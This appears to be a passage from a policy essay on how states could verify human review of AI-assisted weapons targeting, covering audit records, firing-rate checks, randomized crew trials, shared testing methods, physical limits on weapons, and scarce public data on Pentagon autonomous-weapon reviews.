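A hash proves only that nobody changed the record later. If a program pressed the approve button, or a reviewer approved every flag without looking, the file would still look perfect. It would be more convincing if it included what the screen showed, how long the track was open and which other evidence the reviewer consulted. Those details would also require more secrecy, since an enemy could learn from them which drones the classifier misses.

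Some checks don't require access to software. If a battery has one review post and fires six times a minute for ten minutes, its reviewer can have spent at most ten seconds per shot on average. An army that claims 15 seconds of individual review must explain the difference. It might have reviewers at another site or have approved a whole formation at once, so the firing rate alone doesn't prove a violation.

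Trials would provide better evidence of what a crew can do. Foreign observers could watch ordinary crews handle a simulated raid with planted errors, and count how many wrong flags the crews stop and how many flags they get to in time. The results would apply only to the software, workload and level of training tested. The army might send its best crew, so observers should choose the crew at random. American nuclear reviewers similarly forbid applicants to pick their strongest operators.

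States could share a test method even if they kept the results secret. The June memorandum ordered American officials to prepare standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, for publication "where appropriate". Allies could agree on how to plant errors, how many to plant and how to report uncertainty. They could then tell each other only whether a system met the agreed minimum. Rivals are less likely to believe such a report, but they might accept a common method as a first step.

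Physical limits are the easiest to inspect. A steel stop that prevents a gun from turning towards an airport works whatever the targeting classifier does, and an inspector can see it. Similarly, a drone that carries 20 minutes of fuel cannot search for longer than that. A no-fire sector that exists only in software is far harder to verify, because the next update could delete it. A treaty that relied on physical limits would be easier to enforce than one that required human judgement, but it would not prevent many of the failures that human judgement is supposed to prevent.

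Even basic facts are often unavailable. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon. NDTV reports that the only publicly available edition of the American targeting doctrine dates from 2018. Governments could start by publishing totals that would reveal little to an enemy: how many autonomous weapons they have reviewed, how many they rejected, and how often they used each exemption or waiver.
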